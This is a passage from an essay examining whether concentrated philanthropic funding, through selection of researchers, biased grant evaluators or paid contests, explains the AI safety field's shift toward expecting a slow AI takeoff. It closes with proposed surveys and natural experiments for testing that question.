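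Manski lists three sources of evidence about social influence: experiments, records of behaviour, and people's own explanations. The explanations are the easiest to collect in AI safety, but they will probably understate deference, because people don't always notice that they are deferring and may be embarrassed to admit it. Surveys could reduce the embarrassment by asking for two probabilities, one based on the arguments alone and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. Someone might answer 40% and 65% for slow takeoff. Averaging the first numbers would avoid counting Christiano's opinion once for every person who trusts him, though it would still count his arguments once for every person they persuaded.

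## Whether funding changed beliefs or selected people

Colleagues may also think alike because the same funder chose them. A funder can change a field's average opinion without changing anybody's mind, by deciding who can afford to work in it. AI safety is especially vulnerable to this because most of its money comes from a few donors. People who suspect funders of causing the shift usually have an interest explanation in mind instead, in which researchers come to believe what suits their funders.

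### A few large donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave about $400 million that year, or 73% of the roughly $550 million that *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for the field. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, moved about $60 million, mostly by advising other donors. These figures are the compiler's best guesses from public information. They leave out Coefficient's unpublished grants and may count some money twice, since some funders give through others.

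This concentration can be measured by the number of equal-sized funders that would produce it, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026, when, according to the bulletin, $1 billion is expected from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

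Figures for the years of the shift are rougher. *FTX Future Fund and longtermism*, a 2022 forum post, covers all giving meant to benefit the long-term future, not just AI safety. It assumes that all other such donors together gave a fifth as much as Open Philanthropy, which would make Open Philanthropy's share 83%. Individual grants are more solid evidence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and disclosed that Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

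In 2022 the field briefly had a second large funder. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund planned to give $100 million that year, about as much as Open Philanthropy was then giving to long-term causes. One reader of *Historical EA funding data* counted the AI grants listed for the first eight months of the year and found 76 by FTX, worth $20 million, and one by Open Philanthropy, worth $1.8 million. Open Philanthropy often published its grants months late, so these figures probably overstate FTX's lead. The FTX fund collapsed in November. Effective altruist grantmaking as a whole then seemed to decline, according to *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), though data added later changed some of that post's conclusions.

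Counting funders also overstates how many people made independent decisions. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* mentions that Open Philanthropy employees chaired two smaller funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, until the organisations decided to separate more clearly. Max Daniel, a main witness to the shift, was one of the two chairs.

Much more money may be coming from people at AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to an essay quoted in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, those pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if Anthropic went public at its valuation at the time, nearly ten times what Coefficient has given in its history. Not all of that would go to AI safety. 80,000 Hours, which discloses that Coefficient is its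 main funder, says in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. More donors therefore won't necessarily mean many more people judging applications.

### How far selection can move a field

Suppose 50 of a field's 100 researchers expect a fast takeoff and 50 a slow one, and the field grows by 25% a year. Applicants are also evenly divided, but the funder accepts 20% of those who expect a slow takeoff and 10% of those who expect a fast one, so two-thirds of newcomers expect a slow takeoff. After five years the field has about 305 members, and the slow side has its original 50 plus two-thirds of the 205 newcomers, or about 187. Its share has risen from 50% to 61% without anyone changing their mind.

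This is cohort replacement, which takes time. The slow side's share is only 53% after one year and can never exceed 67%. To move a field from 30% to 70% in five years, the funder would have to accept slow-takeoff applicants about eight and a half times as often as other applicants. A milder preference would be enough if most applicants already expected a slow takeoff, but then the funder would be adding to a change that had begun without it.

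Selection poorly explains the change Daniel noticed by the summer of 2017, when the grant to OpenAI was only months old. It could explain more of what happened over the next few years, as the field grew.

### When money favours a method

Selection can also mislead a field about the facts. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with a medical disaster. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so some doctors hoped to prevent attacks with drugs that make the heartbeat regular. They disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was wary of the drugs and counted deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

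Drug companies funded Morganroth and arranged for him to chair a conference on how the American regulator should evaluate the drugs. They cancelled their contracts with another early enthusiast after he found signs of deadly side effects. The quick test gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

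Morganroth recommended the same method in 1978, before the companies funded him, and in 1986. Holman and Bruner conclude that the money didn't change his opinion. It let him publish more, which made him influential, and others learned his method.

They then simulated this process with a version of Zollman's model, in which 20 researchers choose between two treatments. One treatment works 50% of the time and the other 45%. The researchers use different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of somebody already in the field, most often somebody productive. A company that sells the worse treatment pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes it look good enough.

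For example, suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials per round, and the company pays for five of them to run another 100 each. Those five now run 875 of the 2,000 trials, so a newcomer has a 44% chance of learning a method from one of them, up from 25%. In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger sums reduced the likelihood further, even though the simulated researchers updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule and were indifferent to money. The company had no such influence when everyone used the same method, because its choice of whom to fund could not favor one method over another.

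A second funder with no stake in the outcome can make things worse if it rewards productive researchers, because it will favour the ones the company has already made productive. Holman and Bruner found that such a funder helped only if it ignored the work the company had paid for.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that a real company can't know in advance whose methods will favour it. In their model the company has to learn this from each scientist's results, and at first it often funds scientists whose methods don't favour it. The company still prevented agreement on the truth in many runs, especially when methods varied widely. Adding a funder that chose scientists at random reduced the damage, so Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto think it worth exploring lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check.

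Holman and Bruner's mechanism needs a variety of methods, a system in which productive people gain influence, and a funder that can choose whom to support. AI safety had all of these. But a charitable funder has no product to sell, so it is less clear why it would favour slow takeoff. One possible reason is that funders like to see results, and experiments on existing AI systems produce them sooner than mathematical theories do. If people who run experiments are more likely to expect a slow takeoff, a funder could spread that view without holding it or even thinking about takeoff.

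This effect would be weaker than in the model. Morganroth's trials produced data that favoured the drugs, whereas an experiment on a current AI system usually provides little evidence about takeoff. The funder would be supporting people who happen to hold a particular view of takeoff, and that view would spread to newcomers only if they picked it up while learning the method from those people.

### Judges who prefer their own school

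Evaluators can bias a field even if nobody has money at stake. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) model a science with two schools, one of which describes the world better. Established scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's school and never leave it. A randomly chosen established scientist then decides whether each student gets a permanent post. Students from the better school do better research on average, but the judge can't measure research quality perfectly and slightly prefers students from the judge's own school.

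Let α be the probability that an unbiased judge rejects a student from the better school, and β the probability that the judge accepts one from the worse school. The power of the science is 1 − β, the probability of rejecting a student from the worse school. Bias of size ε raises or lowers α and β by that proportion, depending on the judge's school. The better school is certain to win in the end if

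1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε)

If power is lower than this, the better school wins only if its initial share of established scientists is more than

½ × [1 − (1 − α − β)/(ε(α + β))]

Suppose unbiased judges would reject 50% of students from the better school and 60% from the worse one, and that bias makes judges accept their own school's students 20% more often and the other school's 20% less often. The better school would grow from any initial share if power, the percentage of the worse school's students that unbiased judges reject, were at least 67%. Because power is only 60%, the better school needs an initial share of more than 22% to grow. If it starts with 10%, judges from both schools together accept 42% of its students and 46% of the worse school's, so it shrinks.

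Without bias, the better school always wins eventually. With bias, weak tests can let the worse school win permanently, even if its members are no more biased than their rivals. The same can happen if good tests exist but don't affect careers. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures suggesting that radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than milder surgery. In 1968 American surgeons still used it in 86% of breast cancer operations. They had qualified by learning to perform it well. A randomised trial did not confirm Crile's findings until 1981.

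Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that their model could also describe grants, since people who win grants often go on to judge applications. The debate over takeoff speed would then be close to the model's worst case. No test distinguishes the two views, so even an unbiased evaluator would reject applicants from both sides at nearly the same rate. Whichever side started with more than about half of the evaluators would therefore win, whether or not it was right.

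In that form, the model predicts that an established view will survive. If most people in AI safety expected a fast takeoff in 2016, they should have kept appointing others who did. The model can explain the shift only if funders' evaluators were already more inclined than the field to expect a slow takeoff. They may have been, since Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy, but nobody has published what the other evaluators thought at the time.

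The model also assumes that scientists never change their minds. Most respondents to the August 2020 survey had lowered their probability of the "Superintelligence" scenario since joining the field, so this assumption is probably wrong for AI safety. Evaluators' preferences may still have influenced who joined, but that can't explain why respondents later lowered their estimates.

### A census of grantmakers

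In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that several funders had declined to support, wanted to know why five large funders backed so much research and so little political advocacy. He looked up the careers of the people who evaluated their AI safety grants. Fifteen had mainly academic-style research experience, one had clear experience of advocacy, five were borderline, and ten had a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each of the ten as 15% of one, and added some of them to the researchers as well. This gave him 19 researchers and 5 advocates, a ratio of 3.8 to 1.

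The ratio depends heavily on the five borderline cases, ranging from 2.2 to 1 if all are counted as advocates to 8.6 to 1 if all are counted as researchers. He worked from public profiles, classified everyone himself, and counted some recent graduates as researchers. One fund's anonymous evaluators are missing, and the borderline group includes posts Longview had not yet filled.

The census also needs a comparison with the field the funders hired from. He had estimated elsewhere that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. Hiring 24 people at random from that field would yield about 6 advocates on average, and he counted 5. The census therefore gives little sign that funders preferred researchers when hiring. Their earlier grants could have helped create the field's ratio, but showing that would need separate evidence.

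The census also doesn't measure views on takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about takeoff speed but are both researchers by his definition, so a panel made up entirely of researchers could favour either side. A more useful census would record each evaluator's probability of fast takeoff and compare the results with applicants' estimates.

His complaint about how funders decide is more relevant. He argues that they rarely use written scoring criteria, and that they get almost no feedback because nobody can observe whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe. In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, that means low power. Open Philanthropy acknowledged part of the problem in 2016, when it wrote that its approach could leave decisions to an insulated group who reinforce one another's views.

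### Paying for disagreement

Open Philanthropy has also paid people to argue against its views. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest received 135 essays on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and divided $225,000 among six of them (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The FTX Future Fund had started a similar competition in 2022 but collapsed before completing it.

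One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to an essay arguing that investors in financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden increase in an AI's abilities without a matching improvement in its alignment. Other winners argued that deceptive AI is very unlikely by default and that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. A funder that wanted only to hear that its work was urgent is unlikely to have chosen these essays.

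Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament, which Schukraft calls the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute over three years. That commitment to people who might prove it wrong was 28 times the prize money for the essays. However, Open Philanthropy recommended the grants before the institute published the tournament's results, so it may not have known how critical they would be.

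The contest is still weak evidence that funding had no effect on opinion. The funder's judges rewarded essays that changed their own minds, so an argument they could not appreciate would have lost. The prizes totaled less than 0.1% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. A critic might win $50,000 once and still be unable to get a salary for the next five years. Ahmed and her colleagues, who studied prize competitions as a way of spreading the community's ideas, would add that contests draw outsiders into debates on the funder's terms.

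The winning essays also challenged Open Philanthropy mostly from one direction. None of the six titles suggests an argument that takeoff will be faster than people think. Takeoff speed was not one of the contest's questions, and perhaps nobody submitted a good essay making that argument. Schukraft writes that different judges could reasonably have chosen other winners. A contest would be more informative if it published the judges' probabilities before and after they read each essay, and included some judges the sponsor hadn't chosen.

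Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are better evidence, because they supported the people most committed to fast takeoff. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite serious doubts about MIRI's research, then $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Its yearly support for MIRI grew about eightfold during the shift. It may have given more to the other side, but it kept funding people who expected fast takeoff.

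Funding and opinion can also change for the same reason. Suppose an evaluator found "Takeoff speeds" convincing and began to fund more people who thought like Christiano, while the post also changed researchers' minds. Grants and opinion would then move together although neither caused the other, much as prescriptions of tetracycline rose with Lederle's advertising. If the post was right, the funder would have good reason to back more people who agreed with it.

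### Tests that nobody has run

Nobody seems to have tested whether grants affected researchers' views of takeoff. The simplest test would compare the views of researchers who received grants with those of researchers who did not. But a difference could mean that grants changed beliefs, that funders chose people with certain beliefs, or that both grants and beliefs depended on where people worked.

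Asking researchers about their beliefs before and after grants are awarded would help show whether funding changed beliefs or selected people who already held them. Suppose people who get grants give slow takeoff an average probability of 65% beforehand and 70% a year later, while similar researchers without grants go from 50% to 54%. The grants seem to have moved opinion by only one percentage point, since the unfunded researchers moved by four. The 15-point gap existed before the grants, which suggests selection. If both groups had started at 50% and the funded one had risen to 65%, it would look as if the money, or the new colleagues that came with it, had changed people's minds.

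Old forum posts could supply some of the earlier views, allowing a comparison like the one Holman and Bruner made between Morganroth's papers from 1978 and 1986. The best posts would date from well before the application, because people hoping for a grant may adjust what they say, or even what they think.

Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund have scored applications from −5 to +5, and the fund has approved those whose average exceeded a threshold, at one point 2.9. An application that scored 2.8 was probably about as good as one that scored 3.0, so luck largely decided which applicant got the money. If the views of funded and rejected applicants near the threshold later diverged on takeoff, the grants would be a likely cause. With 100 people on each side of the threshold, though, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points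 could easily be due to chance. The fund would also have to share confidential scores, and researchers would have to track down people who may have left the field.

Selection is easier to test with an experiment. Evaluators could score two versions of the same proposal, identical except that one assumes a fast takeoff and the other a slow one. The psychologist Michael Mahoney ran a similar test on journal reviewers in 1977. He gave them papers with the same methods but different results, and they rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their own views. Funders could test their own staff this way fairly cheaply, though the evaluators would have to agree in advance to receive some invented applications.

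The collapse of the FTX Future Fund provides a natural experiment, because Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy had nothing to do with what his grantees thought about takeoff. If his money had influenced their beliefs, those beliefs should have drifted afterwards compared with the beliefs of people whose funders survived. If the fund had only selected people, they should have kept their views, but some would have had to leave the field, changing the average view within it. ChatGPT came out the same month, but both groups saw it, so it shouldn't affect the comparison much.

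This test has weaknesses. The fund had operated for less than a year, which gave it little time to influence anyone, and other funders replaced some of the lost money. Its grantees were a small group, and there may be few records of what they believed before November 2022. The main weakness is that the collapse came after the shift, so even a clear result would show how funding affects opinion in AI safety, but not that it did so between 2016 and 2021.
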